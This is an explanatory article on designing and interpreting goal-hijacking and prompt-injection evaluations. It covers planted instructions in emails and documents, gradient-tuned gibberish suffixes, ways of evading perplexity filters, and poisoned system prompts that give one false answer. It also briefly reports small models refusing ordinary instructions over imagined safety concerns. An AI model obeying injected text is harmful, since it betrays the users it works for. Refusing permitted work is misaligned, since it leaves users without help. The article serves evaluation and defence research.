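# How the choice of prompts affects tests of whether a language model can be hijacked from its task

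## What goal hijacking is and how it is tested

Goal hijacking is an attack on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes it abandon or alter its assigned task and pursue the attacker's aim instead. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of a gardening club, and the minutes contain a line asking for a limerick about tomatoes. The hijack succeeds if the model writes the limerick instead of the summary, and fails if the model returns a summary, even one that mentions the odd line.

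Hijacking a model into writing a limerick harms nobody, but the same weakness matters much more in an agent, a system that lets a model send email, open files or run programs on a user's behalf. The security foundation OWASP put "Agent Goal Hijack" first in its December 2025 list of risks to agents, according to Galileo's *OWASP ASI01*, a vendor's guide to the list.

Goal hijacking can work because models take in instructions and the material to be processed as one text. In September 2022 the software developer Simon Willison described a translation service that placed one fixed sentence, asking for a translation from English to Spanish, before the customer's text. Nothing in such an input firmly marks where the instruction ends and the material begins, so the model may follow an instruction that the customer types. Developers now train models to rank their sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction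 hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to give priority to the most trusted source among system messages, developers, users and text found online. Such training changes how often a model follows the wrong text but does not make it impossible, which is why people measure it.

Prompt injection is the wider class of attacks in which a model follows an instruction in its input that it should not obey. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides these attacks by route. In direct injection, a malicious user types the instruction into the prompt. In indirect injection, which includes the tomato line, the instruction sits in an outside source that the model reads while doing its work, such as a web page or an email. Goal hijacking can take either route, and Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating the Risks* that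 a user's message and a poisoned database both reach the model as input.

### Jailbreaking and prompt leaking

People often confuse hijacking with jailbreaking, which also uses carefully chosen text to make a model misbehave. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by intent. In a jailbreak, the user wants forbidden output, such as instructions for building a weapon, and the attack gets past the model's safety training to obtain it. In a hijack, the user wants something ordinary, and the attack prevents them from getting it.

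A jailbreak test needs forbidden content and a judge who can recognise it, whereas a hijacking test can rely entirely on harmless outputs, such as limericks. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still abandon the user's task to write a limerick, because a limerick breaks no safety rule. A good score on a jailbreak benchmark, such as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), is therefore no substitute for a hijacking test. If the attacker's chosen output in a hijacking test is itself offensive or dangerous, the model may decline because of its safety training, and the tester may wrongly credit it with sticking to the user's task.

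In prompt leaking, the attacker wants to read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation and usually keeps hidden. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) both treat leaking and hijacking as the two main objectives of prompt injection. However, *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) gives "goal hijacking" as another name for prompt injection. Leaking and hijacking can succeed at very different rates on the same model, so anyone comparing two published rates should first check what each one counted.

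### The first measurements

The term "goal hijacking" goes back to Perez and Ribeiro (2022), whose November workshop paper *Ignore Previous Prompt* tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's main commercial model. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, put attack text where a customer's input would go, and counted how often the model printed the attacker's chosen sentence. A program, PromptInject, assembled the attacks from interchangeable pieces: a command to ignore the earlier instructions, a run of characters separating that command from the text before it, and the sentence to print. They also varied the model's settings and version.

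| What Perez and Ribeiro varied | Share of hijacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Verb in the command | "say" 35.7%; "print" 43.6%; "print" in capitals 40.7% |
| Length of the separator | none 43.6%; 4 characters 52.2%; 10 characters 58.6%; 20 characters 56.4% |
| Sentence to be printed | hateful 58.6%; violent 49.3%; harmless 70.0% |
| Version of GPT-3 | ada-001 13.8%; babbage-001 29.5%; curie-001 23.8%; davinci-001 30.5%; davinci-002 58.6% |

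Perez and Ribeiro's headline figure was 58.6% for hijacking, against 23.6% for the best attempt at prompt leaking. The hijacking figure comes from one combination of the davinci-002 version, a ten-character separator and a hateful sentence. With a harmless sentence the rate was 70.0%, and changing one verb shifted the rate by almost eight points. Perez and Ribeiro also concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the last row supports this only roughly. Curie was hijacked less often than the smaller babbage, and most of the rise comes from a single model. With only 35 applications tested, each one accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the rate.

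These figures no longer describe current language models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. The 2022 pattern in the table still holds, in that every choice the experimenters made changed the result.

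### The parts of a test

A hijacking test has seven parts, each of which someone has to choose. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. The user prompt is the legitimate request that the model is supposed to carry out. The attack goal is the response or action the attacker wants, and the injected instruction is the text the attacker adds to the input to get it. The position is where that text appears, such as at the end of the user's message, in the middle of a document, or inside an email that an agent will open. The search method is how the attacker finds the wording, whether by hand, by computation or with the help of another model. The success check is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a hijack.

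Two published tests set up hijacking very differently. Huang and colleagues attacked openly available chat models with a universal suffix, a fixed string meant to hijack the model when added after any user prompt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post first published in January 2025 by NIST, the US standards institute, describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank.

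| Part | Huang and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A standard text asking for helpful, honest and safe answers | The developer's instructions to the agent |
| User prompt | Everyday questions, such as the boiling point of water | Office, travel, messaging and banking tasks |
| Attack goal | A fixed sentence, such as a false security warning with a link | An action, such as sending a login code to a stranger |
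| Injected instruction | A string of 128 tokens (word fragments), mostly gibberish to a human reader | Malicious instructions disguised as ordinary data |
| Position | Directly after the user prompt | Inside data that the agent reads while working |
| Search method | Automatic, using the model's own gradients | Human testers, working against this particular model |
| Success check | The output matches the fixed sentence exactly | The agent completes the attacker's task |

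The attack goal and the injected instruction are the two concepts most easily confused. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, distinguish them with the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes. An attacker who can add a line to the notes might ask for a single unrelated word instead of the announcement, or for the announcement as planned but with the starting time moved from ten o'clock to eleven. A tester could try hundreds of phrasings of the request for the unrelated word, see all of them fail, and still not know whether the model would change the time.

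In their notation, t is the trusted part of the input (the system prompt and user prompt) and u is the untrusted material. The attacker inserts an instruction into u, turning it into u′, and the system f produces the outcome y′ = f(t, u′). The hijack succeeds if y′ contains the violation specified by the attack goal, even if the rest of y′ is correct, as in an announcement where only the hour is wrong.

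An evaluation's prompt set consists of its user prompts, attack goals and injected instructions. If the attacker tunes the attack's wording by trial and error, the user prompts are split into optimisation prompts, which the attacker uses for tuning, and separate test prompts, on which the evaluator counts successes. A static attack uses text fixed in advance, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the text based on how the system under test responds.

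### The attack success rate

Nearly every evaluation reports its result as an attack success rate, or ASR. Give each test case a score s of 1 if the attack achieved its goal and 0 if it did not. For n cases,

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

In an invented example, a model is asked to summarize ten documents, each with the tomato line somewhere inside. For documents 1, 2 and 3, it writes the limerick and no summary. For document 4, it writes a decent summary and adds the limerick underneath. For the other six, it writes a summary and no limerick. The ASR is 30% if a hijack means that the model dropped its task, and 40% if it means that the model did what the injected line asked.

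If we run every case twice more, the results can change, because language models usually involve some randomness. In this example, document 5 yields a bare limerick on the second attempt and document 6 on the third. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and here ASR@3 is 50% under the strict rule and 60% under the lenient one. The same model and ten documents have now produced four defensible figures, depending on the rule and the number of attempts.

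Attackers who can retry care mostly about their chance of success over repeated attempts. When NIST's testers made 25 attempts at each of five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends reporting the probability p that an attack works, along with the average number of attempts needed for it to succeed, about 1/p. Because 1/p is only an average, an attack with p = 0.01 still has a 37% chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row.

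An ASR is also an average over the prompt set, so each kind of document is weighted by its share of the set. Suppose documents 1 to 5 are short notes and 6 to 10 are long reports. On the first run, under the strict rule, the model was hijacked on three of the five notes and none of the reports, which gives rates of 60% and zero. An evaluator who had collected nine notes and one report would expect an ASR of 54%. One with nine reports and one note would expect 6% for the same model, and neither would have made a mistake.

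### What a low rate is evidence of

A successful hijack shows that a particular input can divert the model from its task, but a failed attempt shows much less, because different wording might have worked. An evaluation tries only a small selection of the possible attacks, and the best of these can at most equal the best attack overall. Sampling error aside, the measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve on the same cases. Gong and colleagues write that low rates "provide evidence of resistance to the evaluated attacks."

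An attack consisting of a blank line would score 0% against any model, so a low score can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Real evaluations use stronger attacks, but sometimes not strong enough ones. When Huang and colleagues asked in plain English for the false security warning, they got it on 6.3% of their test prompts. Taken alone, that result suggests a fairly robust model. In the tests that NIST describes, the strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Human testers from the American and British government AI institutes then wrote new attacks for that model, tuning them on some of the office tasks and trying them on others. The best of these hijacked the same, unchanged model in 81% of cases.

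Even a perfect score should be reported with the setting in which the model was tested. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts of one attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the attack's success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th.

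High attack success rates also need careful interpretation, because an attack may assume white-box access (to the model's weights and gradients) when a real attacker has only black-box access (to its outputs). But the more common error is to treat a low rate as a property of the model alone. Huang and colleagues measured success rates of both 5% and 92.6% on Llama-2 with the same attack goal and method, changing only the user prompts on which they tuned the suffix. An evaluator who had stopped at the 5% result would have reported that the model usually resists hijacking.

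## Deciding what the attacker can see and change

Before choosing prompts, an evaluator has to decide which attacker to imitate. A stranger who sends the same email to a thousand people and a customer who spends an afternoon typing to a chatbot may both want to hijack a model, but we learn little about one from testing a model against the other. Security researchers call a description of the attacker's powers a threat model. For goal hijacking, it consists mostly of where the attacker can write, what they know, and how many tries they get.

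### Where the attacker can write

In NTBench, the benchmark of Gong and colleagues, the attacker may only add to u, the untrusted part of the input x = (t, u). C(u) is the set of all versions of u that someone could produce by inserting an instruction at one designated place, and the attacker picks one of them:

x′ = (t, u′), where u′ ∈ C(u).

The attacker can add text to u but cannot delete, replace or reorder anything in it, and cannot touch the trusted part t at all. Some real attackers can do more, since the owner of a web page can rewrite all of it, but the restriction helps separate hijacking from forgery. In the workshop example, an attacker who could edit the planning notes could change ten o'clock to eleven. The model would then announce the wrong time while doing exactly what the user asked, with no way to notice the forgery. When the attacker can only add text, the correct time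 is still in the notes, so a wrong time in the announcement suggests that the model obeyed the attacker. Gong and colleagues also exclude errors that the model makes without any attack.

The text in t and u differs in authority, but u may still contain instructions that the model should act on. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool result that tells an agent to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. A model that ignored every instruction in u would be very hard to hijack but would fail at many ordinary tasks.

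Most tests of agents assume that the attacker is a third party whose text sits in a document, web page or tool result. In *RAISED*, the attacker controls the output of one or more tools and can insert a string at a chosen position, but cannot control the system prompt, the user's request or the model. The evaluators make sure that the agent has any tool the attacker wants it to use. Google DeepMind's tests of its own models, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), assume that the agent always retrieves the poisoned email or calendar entry. Guaranteeing the tool and the retrieval removes failures unrelated to the model's resistance, so the success rates apply only when the malicious text has already reached a model that is able to carry out its instructions.

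When the user is the attacker, the user's text belongs to u instead of t. In the translation service that Willison described, only the developer's instruction is trusted, and whatever the customer types is part of u. Because there is no innocent user whose requests an evaluator could vary, the evaluator has to vary the developer's task, as Perez and Ribeiro did with their 35 applications.

The universal suffix of Huang and colleagues directly follows an innocent user's message. In NTBench the user's message is part of t, which the attacker cannot change, so this attack falls outside that threat model. In the preprint of the same work, *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) specify that the attacker can manipulate only the suffix and often does not know the user's prompt beforehand.

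### What the attacker knows

An attacker can know a lot about the model and nothing about the user, or the reverse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, gave their attacker the weights and gradients of Llama 2 but not the user's instruction. They point out that someone who plants a string in a PDF cannot tell whether the reader will ask for a summary or a search for certain keywords. The attacker in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) has no access to the weights and never sees the system prompt, but knows the user's current request and writes each injection to fit it. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe only the attacker's access to the model, so a paper that gives only the label leaves out what the attacker knows about the user's request.

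Knowing the user's request changes the quantity that the evaluator measures. Let s(δ, i) be the score, 1 or 0, of the injected instruction δ on user prompt i. An attacker who knows the prompt can choose the best instruction for each one:

ASR (prompt known) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_δ s(δ, i).

An attacker who does not know it must choose a single instruction for all of them:

ASR (prompt unknown) = max_δ (1/n) Σᵢ s(δ, i).

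An attacker who knows the user's prompt can never have a lower success rate than one who doesn't. In an invented example with four user prompts, instruction A hijacks the model on prompts 1 and 2, instruction B works only on prompt 3, and nothing works on prompt 4. An attacker who knows the prompt succeeds in 75% of cases, while one who doesn't does best by always using A, which succeeds in 50%. If the evaluator had collected only prompts 1 and 2, both attackers would have scored 100%. A test of an attacker who doesn't know the prompt therefore needs a varied set of user prompts, because a narrow set can hide the disadvantage of not knowing it.

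Huang and colleagues tuned a suffix to each of 50 user prompts and tried each suffix on 1,000 test prompts. On average, a suffix worked on 0.6% of the test prompts. That low rate wouldn't matter to an attacker who knew exactly what the user was going to type, but it makes the suffix nearly useless to any other attacker.

Shi and colleagues write the ignorant attacker's problem as an expectation. The attacker wants the model to send out a piece of private data d, such as a passport number, and knows neither d nor the user's request r. The best injected text is the one that maximises

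E[A(M(r, d, δ), d)],

where M is the model, A is 1 if the model makes the function call that leaks d and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over all the requests and private data that occur in real use. Nobody can calculate this, because nobody has the true distribution of either. The attacker has to practise on made-up conversations that resemble real ones, and the evaluator has to test on them.

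The evaluator's choice of what to vary matters more than the formula. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts with different conversation histories and secrets, and split them into training, validation and test sets. Every prompt had the same user query, which in the email scenarios was a request to summarise the last email. The formula averages over user requests, but the experiment averages only over conversations and secrets, so the attacker can tune the text to the one request used in the test. This is a reasonable simplification for an email assistant, because people often ask for summaries. But we can't tell from the results whether the same malicious email would work if the user had asked the assistant to find a flight number.

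NTBench gives its attacker still more information. The language model that writes the attacks receives the user's request, the relevant documents, an accepted answer and the criteria for a valid attack. For agents, it also receives descriptions of the tools and some information about the starting state. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than the request alone. They need the accepted answer because their attacks aim at outcomes that closely resemble it. A stranger adding a line to someone's planning notes would rarely have all of this information, although a colleague might.

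### How many tries the attacker gets

Attackers can practise before an attack and can also try repeatedly on the real target. Evaluations count these tries differently. Shi and colleagues let their attacker query the model many times while refining the text, then score only the best text from each attack method because they assume the attacker can submit just one. This suits a criminal who rehearses on a private account and then sends a single email to many people. Gong and colleagues fix their attacks in advance and allow three executions per sample.

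Damianakis and Psounis allow up to 601 attempts on a single scenario. After each one, the attacker learns whether it worked and can read a transcript of the agent's tool calls and visible replies. They call this threat model "deliberately permissive", since a real attacker rarely knows so much about the target and risks detection with every failure. They use it because current models resist most fixed attacks, so finding the remaining weaknesses takes a stronger attacker. This choice is reasonable, but as they say themselves, the resulting rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. They report success by number of attempts, so a reader interested in a weaker attacker can look at the rate for fewer attempts.

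Allowing many tries is most realistic when the attacker is the user, who sees every reply and can try again immediately. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page may never learn why it failed.

| Evaluation | Where the attacker writes | Knowledge of the user's request | Access to the model | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | After the external data | None | Weights and gradients | Tuning, then one fixed string |
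| Huang and colleagues | After the user's message | None | Weights and gradients | Tuning, then one fixed string |
| Shi and colleagues | In an email or calendar entry | One query per scenario, used throughout | Outputs, in some attacks also probabilities | Tuning, then the best text |
| Gong and colleagues | In a document or tool result | Full | Outputs only | Three per sample |
| Damianakis and Psounis | In content that the agent reads | Full | Outputs and transcripts | Up to 601 per scenario |

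### A system prompt that lies about one subject

All of these attackers leave the system prompt unchanged, but *CAIN* (Pham and Le, 2025) considers one who writes it. Many people download ready-made system prompts from marketplaces such as PromptBase, which lists more than 200,000 prompts, or from public sites such as GitHub. An attacker could publish a system prompt that looks helpful and works well, except that it makes the model give a wrong answer to one chosen question, such as whether Covid vaccines are safe.

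Training a model to rank its sources should offer little protection here, because the malicious text is in the system prompt, which the model has learned to trust most. The attack also needs a different kind of test, with one set of prompts to show that it works on the chosen question and another to show that the model otherwise behaves normally. Without the second set, a system prompt that made the model wrong about everything would get a perfect score, even though users would quickly abandon the model.

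Pham and Le took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. For each model, they picked 100 target questions that it had answered correctly under an ordinary, hand-written system prompt. The attacker knows the question but not how a user will phrase it, so Pham and Le tuned the malicious prompt on ten paraphrases of each question and tested it on 100 new ones. For normal behaviour, they tuned it on 20 other questions and tested it on 1,000 more, half of which the model had originally answered correctly. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

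| Model | Target questions, ordinary → malicious prompt | Other questions, ordinary → malicious prompt | Gap under the malicious prompt (other minus target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 → 33.4 | 73.1 → 63.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 → 32.7 | 85.0 → 66.8 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 → 28.2 | 52.1 → 44.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 → 34.9 | 56.7 → 50.3 | 15.4 |

Pham and Le treat a larger gap as a sign of a stronger attack, but the gap depends heavily on how they chose the questions. The malicious prompt cut the target score by 72 points on DeepSeek and by only 21 on Llama 2 7B, yet the gap is almost twice as large for Llama. DeepSeek started with a score of 100 on the target questions and 52 on a set where half the questions were ones it had got wrong, so its gap was about minus 48 before the attack. The change in each score is a better guide to the attack's strength than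 the gap.

The measured damage to normal behaviour also depends on the baseline. Qwen's score on the other questions fell by 6 points relative to the ordinary system prompt, but by 20 relative to no system prompt. Random trivia is also a lenient check. Pham and Le observe that an attack on a question about Covid vaccines may also affect answers about vaccines in general, and a user is most likely to notice something odd in the answers to such related questions. A stricter test would include many such questions.

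Pham and Le also attacked some of OpenAI's commercial models, using ten target questions. On GPT-4o mini, the target score fell from 99.3 to 52.4, while the score on other questions rose slightly, from 68.2 to 71.4. All of these models are now old, so the figures mainly illustrate the method. The method failed when they tried to make GPT-4o mini misjudge one scientific paper. The model was right about only 40% of the other papers, with or without the attack, so there was hardly any normal behaviour to preserve.

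### Is an unreadable suffix a realistic threat?

The universal suffix of Huang and colleagues achieved average success rates between 81% and 93% on four open models. But it is 128 tokens of near-gibberish, and neither version of their paper identifies anyone who could add it to another person's prompt.

A malicious browser extension, or a company that resells access to a chatbot, could add the attacker's string to the end of a user's prompt. But either could often change the model's reply as well, and display the false security warning without hijacking the model. A website could also offer the string as a way to improve any prompt, which would fit the threat model exactly, but people would have to be willing to paste in a long string of gibberish. The most plausible route is the one that Liu and colleagues assume, in which the string sits at the end of a document. If an application places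 the document after the user's request, the whole input ends with the attacker's string, much as it does in Huang and colleagues' tests. Those tests used everyday questions and short tasks, however, so the success rates may not carry over to a string that follows a long document. The attacker would also need the weights of the model, or of one similar enough for the string to transfer, and Huang and colleagues did not study transfer between models.

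Suppose that the string does get into the input. A common defence is to filter by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and the filter rejects any input above a chosen threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that this worked against the unreadable jailbreak suffixes of the time, though it could also reject innocent prompts.

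Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on malicious emails aimed at Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024. Against an attack that adds random tokens to a readable request, the filter caught between 68% and 90% of the emails and wrongly flagged at most 1% of innocent ones. It did poorly against attacks written in ordinary language. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter that performs well on emails might reject a lot of legitimate text elsewhere.

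Whether a filter catches a suffix also depends on the text before it, because perplexity is calculated from an average over tokens. In an invented example, each token contributes 3 to the sum in the formula if it is ordinary text and 10 if it is gibberish. A 128-token suffix after an 8-token question gives an average of 9.6 and a perplexity of nearly 15,000. After a 2,000-token document, the same suffix gives an average of 3.4 and a perplexity of about 31, compared with 20 for the document alone. A test that uses only short questions would therefore make this kind of filter look much better than it is. *GhostPrompt* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reports that repeating ordinary text before the suffix lowered the perplexity and let more attacks through. A filter can counter this by checking a short stretch of text at a time. Shi and colleagues got their best results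 with stretches of 20 tokens.

Attackers can also search for suffixes that are less surprising. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), where the forbidden output was the word "purple", a perplexity filter perfectly separated the original suffixes from natural prompts. The researchers then tuned new suffixes to pass the filter, and these had lower perplexity than the natural prompts. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports jailbreak suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for an older method. Both results concern jailbreaks. A universal hijacking suffix is harder to find because it must make the model produce one exact sentence after any prompt. Huang and colleagues could not find a working 64-token suffix within three days of computing, which suggests that further restrictions, such as readability, may be hard to meet.

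In an appendix answering their critics, Huang and colleagues argue, among other things, that unnatural strings are often more effective than natural language and so expose weaknesses that natural language cannot. Their own results support this, since their suffixes succeeded 93% of the time on average against Llama 2, while two handcrafted attacks from earlier work succeeded less than 1% of the time.

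They also argue that a filter blocks the string without making the model more robust. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing two models should leave the filter out, while someone deciding whether to launch a product should test the product with its filter on.

Their last argument is that attackers could hide such strings in sequences of emoji or in invisible characters. This is the only argument that addresses realism directly, and it is the weakest, because they give no success rate for suffixes made this way. Their search picks tokens from the model's whole vocabulary, and a search limited to emoji or invisible characters would have far fewer to choose from. A filter could also still detect a string that is hidden from a human reader.

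The suffix results are therefore good evidence that these models had a serious weakness, but they don't reliably indicate how often anyone could exploit it. To account for this, an evaluator can put the restriction into the threat model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) does this for jailbreaks by counting an attack as valid only if its perplexity stays below a fixed limit. The same rule would work for hijacking. Reporting the success rate with and without it would show how much of an attack's success depends on text that a simple filter could catch.

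## Choosing the user prompts on which success is measured

Once an evaluator has settled on an attacker, the attack needs requests to interrupt. Each test prompt stands for something a user might ask, and the whole set stands for the mix of requests that the system would receive in use. Suppose the set contains m types of task, a share wₜ of the prompts belongs to type t, and the attack succeeds on a share aₜ of those. Then

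ASR = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ.

The rates aₜ depend on the model, the attack and the particular prompts, but the evaluator chooses the weights wₜ. A bank testing its own assistant can take the weights from its records of what customers ask. A researcher comparing models for the public has no such records and usually uses the weights of whichever prompt collection is available.

### Instructions, documents and tools

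The most convenient source is a general instruction collection such as Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model in 2023. The requests are varied, which makes it harder for an attacker to find one string that works on all of them. But most entries have no accompanying text, so there is no document in which a third party could have planted an attack. Such a collection is suitable for testing attacks inside the user's own message, like the universal suffix of Huang and colleagues, but the results are weak evidence about attacks planted in emails.

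Requests to summarise a document or answer questions about it give the attacker a natural place to insert instructions: the document itself. Tasks for agents with tools also provide such places, but the request determines which files and pages the agent opens, and the agent cannot follow instructions in a file it never opens.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same defences on several kinds of task. One defence, PromptLocate, tries to find the injected text and cut it out. Another, Meta-SecAlign 8B, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained to resist injection. In the paper's own benchmark, a model reviews papers, screens résumés, reviews code and summarises email threads, with inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

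| Prompt set | Kind of task | ASR, no defence | ASR, PromptLocate | ASR, Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Short language tasks | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Single tool calls | 61% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | Agent tasks with several steps | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| LongPIBench | Long documents | 98% | 45% | 78% |

An evaluator who used any one of the first three sets would have concluded that both defences work almost perfectly. The last row may exaggerate the contrast. Liu, Jia and colleagues describe all four rows as results of one attack, but the figures in the last row equal the averages they report elsewhere for a stronger attack, which impersonates someone in authority. The stronger attack cannot explain the whole contrast, because they report that the weaker one also succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign on their synthetic papers.

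They also varied the length of the input while keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 0% of the time when the input was only the abstract, 2% when it was the abstract and two sections, and 78% when it was the whole paper. The 78% is again the average over all four tasks. They separately report 100% for full papers, so the effect of length is, if anything, larger than this comparison suggests.

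Synthetic documents can also give different results from real ones. In tests by Liu, Jia and colleagues, the impersonation attack succeeded on 100% of synthetic résumés but 42% of real résumés from a careers website. Real email threads, however, were more vulnerable than synthetic ones. Liu, Jia and colleagues say the trends in the two kinds of data closely match, which is fair for the paper reviews but hard to accept for the résumés.

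The user's request can even determine whether a case is an attack at all. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe a document containing a request to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been hijacked if the user wanted a summary, but not if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. They also describe an instruction hidden in an invoice that applies only if the user asks to pay the invoice. On a test set of only summary requests, this attack would have a success rate of zero, however vulnerable the model.

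Some requests lead to the attacker's preferred outcome without any attack. In LongPIBench, GPT-4o approved 27% of the synthetic code changes both when nobody had tampered with them and when they contained a simple instruction to approve. An evaluator who reported only the result under attack would count approvals that the model gives anyway as hijacking. For the real papers, Liu, Jia and colleagues used submissions that a conference had rejected. Only 2% of these received the very high score that the attacker wanted when there was no attack, so almost all such scores under attack were due to the attack.

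### Size and variety

A large set of prompts can still be narrow. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 prompts per scenario, all containing the same user request. Chang and colleagues warn that people mistake a benchmark's size for its coverage. Adding prompts of the same kind makes the estimate for that kind more precise, but only new kinds of request can show whether the attack works more broadly.

In practice many sets are small as well. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual collections for jailbreak tests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use only some of them. They cite evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Researchers may cut a set to save computing, to concentrate on harder cases or to discard bad prompts, and often do not document how they chose. Beyer and colleagues point out that cutting a set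 to save computing creates more work for others, because anyone who wants a fair comparison must rerun all the earlier methods on the new selection. They recommend using the full set or, where that takes too much computing, a fixed subset defined in advance. The same advice makes sense for hijacking tests.

### Keeping only the attacks that work

Selecting harder cases can change an ASR far more than taking a random sample. One example is the hijacking benchmark that *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) built from an online game. Each player protected a bank account with a defence, which was text placed before and after whatever a visitor typed. The defence told GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply "access granted" only to a secret code. Other players, who could see neither the text nor the code, tried to get in. Because the attacker is the user here, the defences set the legitimate task,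 as user prompts do in other tests.

Toyer and colleagues started with 39,371 unique defences. They discarded near-duplicates and defences with long access codes, since such codes were often attacks themselves. They then tested each remaining defence with its correct code on three reference models, PaLM 2, Claude Instant 1.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept it only if at least two of them granted access. This left 3,839 defences, about one in ten.

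Tensor Trust took its attacks from texts that players had used against more than one account and that had broken into at least one account without containing its code. This gave 1,586 suspected hijacking attacks. The researchers paired defences and attacks at random and kept only the pairs in which the attack fooled at least two of the three reference models. They then removed by hand the pairs in which even a well-behaved model could not be expected to respond correctly, and those in which an attempt to extract the defence had hijacked the model by accident. The finished benchmark has 775 pairs.

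Researchers call this kind of selection adversarial filtering. It removes the cases that are easy for the models, and its effect on the ASR follows from arithmetic. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 or 0 according to whether a pair fools each reference model. Every pair that survives has s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 2, so over the whole benchmark

(ASR₁ + ASR₂ + ASR₃) / 3 ≥ 2/3.

The average success rate against the three models must therefore be at least 67%, apart from small changes between runs, even if the models had resisted 99% of the original random pairs. Toyer and colleagues measured an average of 75%.

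| Model | Used in the filtering? | Attacks that succeeded | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Yes | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Yes | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 49.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude 2 | No | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 33.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4 | No | 15.7% | 81.7% |

The three reference models have the three highest rates in this table, which we should expect however robust they are. The benchmark could include an attack that worked on PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, but it excluded any that worked only on GPT-4. The players had also developed their attacks against GPT-3.5, and some exploited its peculiarities, such as a rare token that made it disregard instructions. Toyer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well partly because it resisted these known weaknesses of GPT-3.5. The comparison among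 the other models is fairer, but it still uses attacks that succeeded against older systems.

The last column shows how well each model does the task when it isn't under attack. Llama 2 7B resisted about two-thirds of the attacks, more than any other model in the table except GPT-4, but it also rejected the correct code four times out of five. Toyer and colleagues found that the smaller Llama models often refused to follow any instructions because of imagined safety concerns. A model that follows no instructions cannot be hijacked, so the test prompts need to be ones that the model can carry out when nobody is attacking it. An evaluator can drop the prompts that a given model fails, but then each model faces a different set. Toyer and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prompts and reporting both columns.

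Their paper also describes its filter inconsistently. The caption of the main results chart describes the defences as valid on all three reference models and the attacks as successful against at least one, whereas the main text gives two out of three for both. The results fit the main text. When tested again, the reference models accepted between 78% and 89% of the correct codes, but they should have accepted nearly all of them if every defence had worked on all three models.

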